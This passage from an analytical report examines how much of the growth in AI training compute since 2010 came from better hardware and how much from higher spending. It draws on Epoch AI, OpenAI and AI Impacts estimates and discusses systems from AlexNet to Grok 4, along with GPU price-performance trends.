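| Training compute | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5,400× | 100% |

The number of GPUs accounts for ln 400 / ln 5,400, or about 70%, of the growth, and faster chips for only a ninth.

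These are physical shares. Calculating economic shares would require the prices of the cards, but the trend in GPU price-performance can substitute for them. At 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, price-performance would have improved about 3.1-fold in the four years between the two runs. Hardware's share would then be 13%, close to its physical share, and spending would account for the other 87%.

One pair of training runs can illustrate the method but can't establish the trend, because the shares depend on which runs are compared. Xception, an image network published a month before Neural Architecture Search, used 60 GPUs, each with a peak of 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, for 30 days. Between AlexNet and Xception, the number of chips accounts for 50% of the growth in compute, and chip speed and training time for about 25% each. Chip speed's share is more than twice what it is between AlexNet and Neural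 Architecture Search, because Xception's developers used faster GPUs.

Utilization may also have fallen, although the comparison assumes it was equal. OpenAI's second set of estimates, made by counting operations directly, implies that AlexNet reached about 31% of peak speed and Neural Architecture Search about 24%. Both estimates are rough, but if they are right, part of the increase in chips only made up for lower efficiency.

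Unlike AlexNet, Neural Architecture Search also trained many networks, 12,800 in all. By OpenAI's count, each took an average of about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of what AlexNet took. Google's 800 GPUs were mostly running these small trainings, which OpenAI counted as one because they served a single result. Putting the same computation into one network would have been much harder in 2016.

### A doubling every 3.4 months or every six?

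OpenAI estimated from 15 systems published between 2012 and 2018 that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. Epoch AI later fitted a trend to 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 and got a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 2.4 million, while doubling every 5.6 months multiplies it by about 7,400.

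Part of the difference arises because the estimates cover different years. When Epoch AI limited its data to the years OpenAI covered, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months. But with only 31 systems, the interval around that estimate ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so these data don't exclude the slower rate.

Growth rates fitted to short periods can also be misleading. Epoch AI's doubling time was 4.5 months for the years after AlphaZero and 5.7 months for the whole period since AlexNet, so growth looked faster in both halves of the period than over the whole. This is possible because the line fitted to the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twentieth of where the earlier line ends. A few very large systems near the end of a short period can make its fitted line steeper even if later systems don't continue that trend.

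Epoch AI prefers another explanation, in which a separate group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo. Companies with big budgets trained these models with roughly a hundred times as much compute as ordinary notable systems used. Compute for the large-scale models doubled about every ten months until 2022, while compute for ordinary systems continued to double about every six months. On this view, OpenAI's trend line was steep because it started with ordinary systems and ended with large-scale ones.

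The split between large-scale models and the rest is partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection, and said they weren't confident in the distinction. Later additions to the data make the break look less sudden. In Epoch AI's current table, the first AlphaGo was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in October 2015, but a language model called SNM-skip had already used 3.0 × 10²⁰ in December 2014. More such cases may be missing, because Epoch AI's *Inclusion* describes the database's coverage of 2010–2018 as fair but less thorough than for later years.

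### The AlphaGo Zero estimate

OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 without studying human games. That implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 230 times less. The lower figure is fairly recent, since *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still put the system above 10²³ FLOP.

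Epoch AI's table doesn't include a reason for the revision, but a calculation suggests one. AlphaGo Zero played games against itself and then adjusted its network using positions from those games. DeepMind reported 3.1 million adjustments, each based on 2,048 positions, or 6.3 billion positions in total. Based on the network's published design, evaluating one position takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Tripling this to cover the adjustments, as Epoch AI usually does, and multiplying by the number of positions gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the figure in the table.

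That calculation leaves out the games. DeepMind reported 29 million of them, with 1,600 simulations before each move. If a game lasts 200 moves and each simulation evaluates one position, the games took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, within a factor of about two of the number behind OpenAI's headline. The two published figures therefore almost certainly measure different things. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* allowed contributors to calculate compute from either GPU-hours, which can include the games, or the network's updates, which exclude them. In *Zero performance*, a discussion among developers of Go programs about reproducing the system, one participant treated the network's training time as zero because generating the games took so much longer.

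The larger compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, which includes the games it played to generate training data, is more useful for dividing growth between hardware and spending, because DeepMind had to pay for the chips that played those games. But nearly all of that computation went into producing data, so the figure is a poor guide to how much compute other developers could put into training a network.

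The next table shows how much the measured pace depends on this system. Each row compares AlexNet, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, with one later system. GNMT is Google's neural translation system.

| Later system | Training compute | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 14,000× | 3.5 months |
| Neural Architecture Search, November 2016 | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4,700× | 4.0 months |
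| AlphaGo Zero with its games, October 2017 | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 300,000× | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero without its games, October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1,400× | 5.8 months |

The headline growth figure of 300,000-fold depended entirely on AlphaGo Zero, but the doubling time would have been short anyway, because the largest runs had grown almost as quickly by late 2016. AlphaGo Zero extended that pace by another year. Without it, GNMT would still have held the record in October 2017, and the doubling time from AlexNet to that date would have been 4.4 months. Similarly, in Epoch AI's regressions, removing all seven large-scale models from the period up to AlphaZero lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

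GNMT is an uncertain replacement, however. Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version whose running time OpenAI knew, but went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

### What the growth cost

Early cost estimates also suggest that spending accounted for most of the growth in training compute. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, written when AlphaGo Zero was still the largest experiment, estimated that the cost of the largest experiments rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It subtracted the improvement in price-performance, which it assumed to be tenfold every 4 to 12 years, from growth in compute of about 0.97 orders of magnitude a year. These figures imply that better hardware accounted for between 9%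 and 26% of the growth.

Epoch AI's 2023 cost study of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 found that computing costs for the final training run grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56). Its main method was to divide each system's compute by the price-performance of a typical GPU at the time of publication, assuming 35% utilization and a two-year life for every chip. These assumptions could make any single cost estimate far off, but they affect the growth rate only if the true values changed over time.

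The method derives spending from compute and chip prices, so its estimate isn't independent evidence that developers spent more. It also treats every system as if it had run on GPUs. A system that ran on CPUs in 2009 probably cost more than the estimate, so the method may exaggerate the growth of spending in the first few years. A second method, which used the prices of the Nvidia GPUs used to train 48 of the systems, gave slightly slower growth of 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the smaller sample.

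Cost estimates for individual projects vary widely. AI Impacts put AlphaGo Zero's computing at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments, while Epoch AI's 2022 study cites an estimate of $35 million. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million to buy. Even if these figures were several times too high or too low, they would still be far above the few dollars that AlexNet's run would have cost.

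### The slowdown around 2018

Growth at the frontier then slowed. In a 2024 update with three times as much data, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest at release. Their training compute grew 6.9× a year up to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months. Over the full record to May 2024, a trend line with a change in slope around 2018 fitted better than a straight one. After that change, compute grew 4.2× a year, doubling every 5.8 months. The change could have come anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. For notable models as a whole, allowing for a change in slope did not reliably improve the fit.

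Some slowdown appears in every version of the analysis, but its size is uncertain because it depends on how Epoch AI treats outliers and fits the trend. The 4.2× figure leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Including them, at the high compute estimates of the time, makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3× a year. Leaving them out but allowing the trend line to jump as well as change slope gives 4.8×.

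The largest training runs also show the slowdown. In Epoch AI's current table, the record grew only from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to 8.7 × 10²¹ in May 2018, and no system passed 10²² until September 2019. Counting the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's games only shifts the pause. By OpenAI's figure, AlphaGo Zero's 2017 record would have stood until GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

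Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available. Once developers saw that larger runs gave better results, they could expand quickly by using more of the chips they had or could easily get. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed better hardware and large dedicated clusters, which they had to plan and pay for in advance. A run of that size would take about 3,000 GPUs of the type Google used for Neural Architecture Search, running for the same length of time, which is nearly four times as many as Google used.

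The low cost of AlexNet fits this explanation, and so does the long pause near 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI isn't confident in the explanation, however. Its 2022 study suggested other reasons for slower growth among the largest models, including a global chip shortage, limited budgets and the difficulty of building large clusters. The shortage began in 2020, too late to explain a change around 2018. Budgets and engineering remain plausible causes, and both would have mattered more once developers had used up the spare capacity.

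## How large have the shares of hardware and spending been since 2018?

Spending has probably accounted for about three quarters of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, and better hardware for about a quarter. The physical and economic ways of dividing the growth give similar percentages for these years, although they count different things. Both rely mostly on models released before mid-2025, because developers have since disclosed too little to show how fast the largest runs have grown.

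### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI divided the growth among three physical factors: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the training time. It used 63 models that were among the ten largest at release, leaving out models made by training an existing model a little further. It then fitted a separate straight line to each factor on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers refitted the lines 500 times on resampled data, a method called bootstrapping, and the ranges in the table cover the middle 80% of the results.

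| Factor | Yearly growth | 80% range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

For chip speed, the share is ln 1.41 divided by the sum of the three logarithms, or 27%.

The three factors multiply to only about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly. They fall short because each trend line is fitted to a different set of models, since a developer may reveal which chips it used but not how many or for how long. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three figures and multiplied those figures before fitting a line, it got 4.27×, close to the direct measurement. Dividing by the logarithm of 4.17 instead would lower chip speed's share to 24% and leave about 9% of the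 growth unexplained.

Utilization might explain some of the growth. The weak upward trend across the 22 models with utilization estimates would account for 7% of the growth, with a 90% interval of 0–12%. Including it would reduce chip speed's share from 27% to 25%.

The results hold up fairly well when more or fewer models are included. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the five and the fifteen largest models at each date and found no statistically significant differences, though among the top five the number of chips accounted for a larger share of the growth, at 48%. New chips arrive in generations, so a smooth line may not describe chip speed well, but a step function fitted to the same data gave much the same yearly growth.

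The starting year matters more. With 2017 included, chip speed grew 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×, which would raise its share to about 33% if the other factors stayed the same. The likely reason is that around 2017 developers began moving from 32-bit to faster 16-bit arithmetic, which newer chips could do on special circuits called tensor cores. Epoch AI used each chip's speed in the format the developer reported, or in the most likely format if the developer reported none, so an earlier start captures more of the switch.

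Data on AI supercomputers provide a partial check. More chips and faster chips together raised the speed available to a training run by about 2.4× a year, close to the 2.5× that Epoch AI found for leading AI supercomputers since 2019. But Pilz and colleagues attributed the supercomputers' growth equally to the number of chips and their speed, whereas the number of chips contributed more in the data on training runs. The combined growth is therefore better established than the split between chip count and chip speed.

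The contribution of longer runs is less certain. In a later analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training compute for similar models grew 4.8× a year. At those rates, longer runs would account for about a fifth of the growth since 2020, compared with a third in the analysis that starts in 2018. Cottier and colleagues cite an even slower rate for training time, 1.2× a year, but for notable models in general, most of which are far from the frontier.

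### What the runs cost

The economic division depends on how fast training costs have grown. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models rose 2.4× a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 shows training costs rising faster, at 3.5× a year, and training compute for frontier language models rising 5× a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 3.5 shows that computation per dollar grew 1.43× a year. The hardware share is then ln 1.43 / ln 5, or 22%, and spending accounts for the other 78%.

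The 2.4× figure covers the hardware's loss in value during the final training run, plus electricity. It excludes the data-centre building, purchased training data, and all experiments and failed attempts. On average, accelerators made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting the servers 17% and energy 9%.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the same kind of runs at public cloud rates. Rental prices include the cloud company's other expenses and its profit, and the resulting costs were about twice as high on average. They grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year, so the choice between owning and renting has little effect on the estimated growth in cost.

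Epoch AI doesn't give a method or an interval for the 3.5× figure on its dashboard, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what the estimate includes. The next table compares the published rates. For Cottier and colleagues' estimates, it uses the 4.17× growth in compute from the physical analysis, although that analysis starts two years later and includes newer models.

| Cost estimate | Growth in cost | Growth in compute | Computation per dollar | Hardware share |
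|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and energy, since 2016 | 2.4× | 4.17× | 1.74× | 39% |
| Cloud rental, since 2016 | 2.5× | 4.17× | 1.67× | 36% |
| Hardware and energy without TPUs, since 2016 | 3.0× | 4.17× | 1.39× | 23% |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, since 2020 | 3.5× | 5× | 1.43× | 22% |

Much of the gap between 39% and 22% disappears when models trained on Google's TPUs are left out. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. For the fourth generation, they estimated that a chip cost about $2,200 to make and that an equivalent GPU sold for about $12,100, and they used a figure in between, about $5,200. Errors in these estimates could distort the trend, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the cloud method uses rental prices instead and still gives 2.5×. Leaving out TPUs also removes nearly half the models, and Google's costs may have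 followed a different trend.

Early game-playing systems also make costs appear to grow more slowly. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, in 2023 dollars, AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 in 2017, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in 2019. GPT-3 cost only $2 million in 2020, although it took almost five times as much compute as OpenAI Five. AlphaGo Zero cost about 30 times as much per FLOP as GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. Its cost probably includes the chips used to play its games, which the compute figure leaves out.

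Expensive systems near the start of a trend flatten its slope. The 5× rate for compute covers only language models, so it makes sense to use the cost of language models too when dividing the growth between hardware and spending. Three of the largest models show how that cost changed.

| Model | Published | Training compute | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
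| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, while its cost grew about 250-fold and computation per dollar about 6.5-fold. Hardware's share of the growth was therefore about 25%. Epoch AI rounds the costs to one significant figure, and that rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from 20% to 30%.

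Costs grew about 3× a year both between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and between GPT-4 and Grok 4. That is faster than Cottier and colleagues' trend of 2.4× a year and slower than the dashboard's 3.5×. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, those trends would have led to about $300 million and $730 million by July 2025, while Grok 4 cost $500 million. But if the comparison starts with OpenAI Five instead of GPT-3, costs grew only 2.4× a year up to Grok 4, and hardware's share rises to 46%. The choice of early systems can therefore change the result more than the choice of accounting method.

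Companies' total spending on computing has grown at similar rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it is rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include experiments and running models for customers, so they are weak evidence of how fast the cost of one training run is growing. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. A company could double its total budget without making its largest run any bigger, or make that run several times bigger within the same budget.

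### Why the two divisions nearly agree

The number of chips and the training time together account for 73% of the growth in the physical division, while spending accounts for 78% in the economic division. These shares would be equal if a chip-hour cost the same every year and utilization didn't change, because spending would then grow as fast as the number of chip-hours, and computation per dollar as fast as the speed of a chip.

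The actual figures fit this fairly well. If compute grows 5× a year and chips become 1.41× faster, developers need about 3.5× as many chip-hours each year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows cost growing at the same rate, which implies that the price of a chip-hour has stayed about level. Chip speed accounts for 21% of the 5× growth, almost the same as the economic hardware share of 22%. The original 27% was higher because the three factors in that analysis multiply to only 3.6×.

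Chip-hours grew about 2.6× a year in the physical analysis (1.69 × 1.53). If costs grew only 2.4× a year, as the trend since 2016 suggests, the price of a chip-hour must have fallen about 7% a year instead of staying level. Both results are possible because they cover different years and models, but they can't both be true of the same runs.

The two divisions can give different results when the maker of the chips changes. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google trained on its own TPUs, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost an estimated $30 million. GPT-4, published nine months earlier, took less than half as much compute and cost an estimated $40 million. Google got about three times as much computation per dollar, partly because it didn't pay another company's profit margin on the chips. In the economic division, that counts as an improvement in hardware, even if the chips are no faster. Paying more for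 a faster chip, by contrast, raises the share of spending.

Developers can also get more FLOP from the same chip by switching to shorter number formats, because a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one FLOP. According to the September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, lower-precision formats reduced the power needed for a given amount of training compute eightfold over ten years, and more efficient hardware reduced it 12-fold. The eightfold gain is about 1.23× a year.

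Price-performance measured at a fixed precision misses the gain from lower-precision formats. Cottier and colleagues used a 32-bit trend of about 1.38× a year to estimate how quickly chips lose value, and they noted that lower-precision formats would make the improvement faster. If those formats also raised computation per dollar by 1.23× a year, the total would be 1.7× a year. That is close to the 1.74× implied by costs rising 2.4× a year, so the 39% hardware share since 2016 may reflect a real gain, largely from the move to 16-bit arithmetic near the start of the period, and not just doubtful TPU prices.

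Hardware's share of the growth since 2018 is more plausibly closer to a quarter. Most frontier developers had already gained from switching to 16-bit formats by early in the period, and the comparison of language models from 2020 to 2025 gives 25% without relying on a fixed-precision trend. Later moves to 8-bit or shorter formats could raise hardware's share again, but only for a while, because each switch can happen only once.

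### Whether the largest runs paused

The largest known training runs have grown unevenly. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest run from December 2023 until February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, which used seven times as much compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed that month at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 reached 5.0 × 10²⁶ in July. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI concluded that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

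OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it on narrower tasks such as solving problems step by step. Post-training had used only a small part of the compute, so increasing it several times over cost little and brought large improvements. Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary because post-training would soon become expensive too, and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

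A chip shortage added to the problem, according to the AI news site Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

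Chips are less likely to be the obstacle now. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. At 40% utilization, it could supply about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nine times as much as Grok 4's training took. Training compute would reach almost exactly that level by December 2026 if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

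Nobody outside the companies knows whether a developer has done this. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It put growth since 2020 at about 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, but such a trend can stay steep even if the data for its last year include few of the largest models. Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, has no compute estimate for any closed model OpenAI or Anthropic released after February 2025, or for any Gemini model released after February 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much more capable models since then, and some of them may well have taken more compute than Grok 4.

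Whether any training run has exceeded Grok 4 has a moderate effect on the shares. If none has, the record for training compute has stood for almost a year and a half, and its growth since GPT-3 has averaged 3.1× a year. If the largest runs kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, the average is 4.4× a year. With computation per dollar improving 1.43× a year, hardware's share would be about 31% in the first case and 24% in the second. Spending would account for more than two thirds of the growth in either case.

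The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer has disclosed. If the figure for Grok 4 were off by up to a factor of three, growth since GPT-3 could be anywhere from 3.4× to 5.3× a year instead of 4.2×. A trend fitted to dozens of models is less sensitive to one error, but several estimates may be wrong in the same direction. For a few closed models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. This method would overestimate the compute used by a company that had learned to train better models with less.

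### The three periods compared

Training compute for notable models of all sizes has grown fairly steadily since 2010. Epoch AI's fit to 428 of these models gives growth of 4.7× a year, a doubling every 5.4 months, although the analysis's headline figure is 4.4×. The 2018 dividing line therefore matters mainly for frontier models, whose compute growth slowed around then.

The table below uses the economic division throughout, so its hardware doubling times are for price-performance or the nearest available substitute. Before 2010, the hardware range runs from the 18-month doubling time of Moore's law to AI Impacts' measure of FLOP/s per dollar, and excludes Nordhaus's much faster rate after 1980. For 2010–2018, the compute range runs from OpenAI's estimate to Epoch AI's, which extends to 2022. The hardware rate for that period is the GPU trend from Epoch AI's 2023 cost study. Since 2018,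 the hardware range corresponds to improvements of 1.35× to 1.49× a year.

| Period | Compute doubling time | Hardware doubling time used | Hardware share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | About 20 months | 18–28 months | 72–111% | Moderate that hardware supplied most of the growth; low for the exact share, with only 19 systems and no data on spending |
| 2010–2018 | 3.4–5.6 months | 30 months | 11–19%, or about 35% if the switch from CPUs to GPUs brought a tenfold gain | High that spending dominated; moderate for the share |
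| Since 2018 | 5.2–5.8 months | 21–28 months | 19–28% | Fairly high up to early 2025; low for the largest closed models since then |

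## How fast does the computing power bought by a dollar improve?

If developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow about as fast as price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys. Most recent estimates put its growth at 30% to 50% a year, which doubles it every 1.7 to 2.6 years. The highest estimate covers only three years and is raised by a new chip generation and a very short number format, so 30–40% is a safer guide to a longer period. Even that rate may be hard to sustain, because much of the past gain in chip speed came from changes that chipmakers can't repeat many more times, and some of it probably depended on growing demand.

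### Why the estimates differ

The simplest method divides a chip's speed on its specification sheet by its list price. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* did this for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, using 32-bit speed, and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the 95% interval for that estimate, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the slower rate. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had moved to better cards over time, which would mean that part of the faster trend reflects what they chose to buy.

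The rate of improvement can depend much more on the number format than on the choice of chips. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a given speed would become ten times cheaper in 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit, and 5 years for a 16-bit instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. These correspond to doubling times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years for computing power per dollar. Epoch AI had little confidence in the 1.5-year figure because it rested on nine data points.

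Shorter formats produce such different results because they arrived with a large jump in speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. With 32-bit speed doubling every 2.3 years, a gain of that size would normally take about seven years.

Estimates differ in whether they include this jump. Epoch AI tracked tensor cores separately, so its main trend lines exclude it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, combined tensor cores and ordinary circuits in one series because, they argue, the two compete for space on the same chip. They took the fastest 16-bit speed of each of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, using 32-bit speed for older models that had no 16-bit circuits.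 Speed grew 62% a year, launch prices 15%, and speed per dollar 41%.

Growth of 41% a year is a fair measure of what buyers gained, but a poor basis for a forecast, because part of it came from a one-time switch to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. Over 18 years, that rate comes to about 470-fold. If the switch supplied an eightfold gain, everything else supplied about 59-fold, or 25% a year. This correction is rough, since the eightfold figure is an average over several chips. Economists who left out tensor cores got a similar result. Baily and colleagues, as cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, found that the price of a given 32-bit speed fell about 24% a year, so each dollar bought about 32% more speed each year.

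*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports the result of the Epoch AI series that counts server equipment as well as the chip, which is closer to what a developer actually pays. Epoch AI's figure had risen to 37% by early 2026, and its dashboard now gives 49%, from a newer series based on sales.

| Estimate | Hardware | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
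| AI Impacts, 32-bit | GPUs | To 2020 | 14% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-and-add | GPUs | To 2020 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit | 33 chips used in machine learning | 2010–2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Rahman | Leading GPUs with their servers | To 2024 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | AI chips | To early 2026 | 37% | 2.2 years |
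| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, actual sales | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The price data behind all of these estimates is weak. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find a reliable price. They also didn't adjust for inflation, so the inflation-adjusted rates would be a little higher than those in the table.

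### What buyers got for their money after 2023

For the 49% estimate, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divided it by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

The average weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending, so a cheap, powerful chip that hardly anyone buys barely affects it, while a chip that accounts for half of the spending gets half of the weight. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers, with dollar figures in constant 2025 dollars. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long gets the same score in both formats.

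A line fitted to the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 shows computing power per dollar growing 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024. Computing power per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, with the computing power per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

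| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

When gains come in bursts, the measured rate depends heavily on when the measurement stops. The average rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, a span of two and three-quarter years, which is 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the flat stretch came first. If the average had then stayed level for another year, the rise since early 2023 would have been only 28% a year.

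The mix of sellers also affects the result. Epoch AI priced Nvidia's chips at what customers paid, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies paid their manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, partly because its price left out a profit margin like Nvidia's. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5% of that quarter's spending and 11% of the performance. If such chips gained market share, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved, but buyers can make that saving only once.

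Rising prices could have the opposite effect, but the series would mostly not reflect them because it ends in 2025 and uses a single price for every chip except the H100.

### The GB300 and the P100

Epoch AI also compared two Nvidia chips released nine years apart, the P100 from 2016 and the GB300. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, and it delivers about 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year, which matches the trend. A comparison over nine years is much less sensitive to the timing of a single generation than a shorter one.

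The 200-fold figure, however, seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the P100 at 19 × 10¹² operations a second with 16-bit numbers. They list the B300, which uses the same Blackwell Ultra processor as the GB300, at 4,500 × 10¹² with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 × 10¹² with 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, but here going from 8 bits to 4 triples it. If speed is measured as operations per second multiplied by bits per number, the B300 is about 184 times as fast as the P100 when it uses 4-bit numbers and 118 times as fast when it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so only the 4-bit speed comes close to 200.

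Training compute is a count of operations, regardless of how many bits each number has, so how much a developer gained depends on the number format it trains in. The next table divides the B300's speed by the P100's and uses Epoch AI's price ratio for the GB300.

| Format on the B300 | Speed compared with a P100 at 16 bits | Operations per dollar | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 118× | 22× | 1.41× |
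| 8-bit | 237× | 43× | 1.52× |
| 4-bit | 737× | 134× | 1.72× |

For a developer that trained in 16-bit numbers throughout, computation per dollar would have grown 1.41× a year, doubling about every two years. Switching to 8-bit numbers would have raised the growth rate to 1.52× a year.

The same issue inflates the sales series, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the series' last quarter. If the GB300's score is reduced to match its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, the fitted trend falls from 49% to about 40% a year, and growth from the first quarter to the last falls from 40% to about 30%. These corrections are approximate, but they bring the newest estimate back into the range of the older ones.

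### Where faster chips came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said in a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that the peak speed of one Nvidia GPU rose about 5,000-fold over 12 years, doubling roughly every year. He attributed very little of this to smaller transistors. The shares below use logarithms, like the earlier shares of hardware and spending.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share |
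|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | About 13× | 30% |
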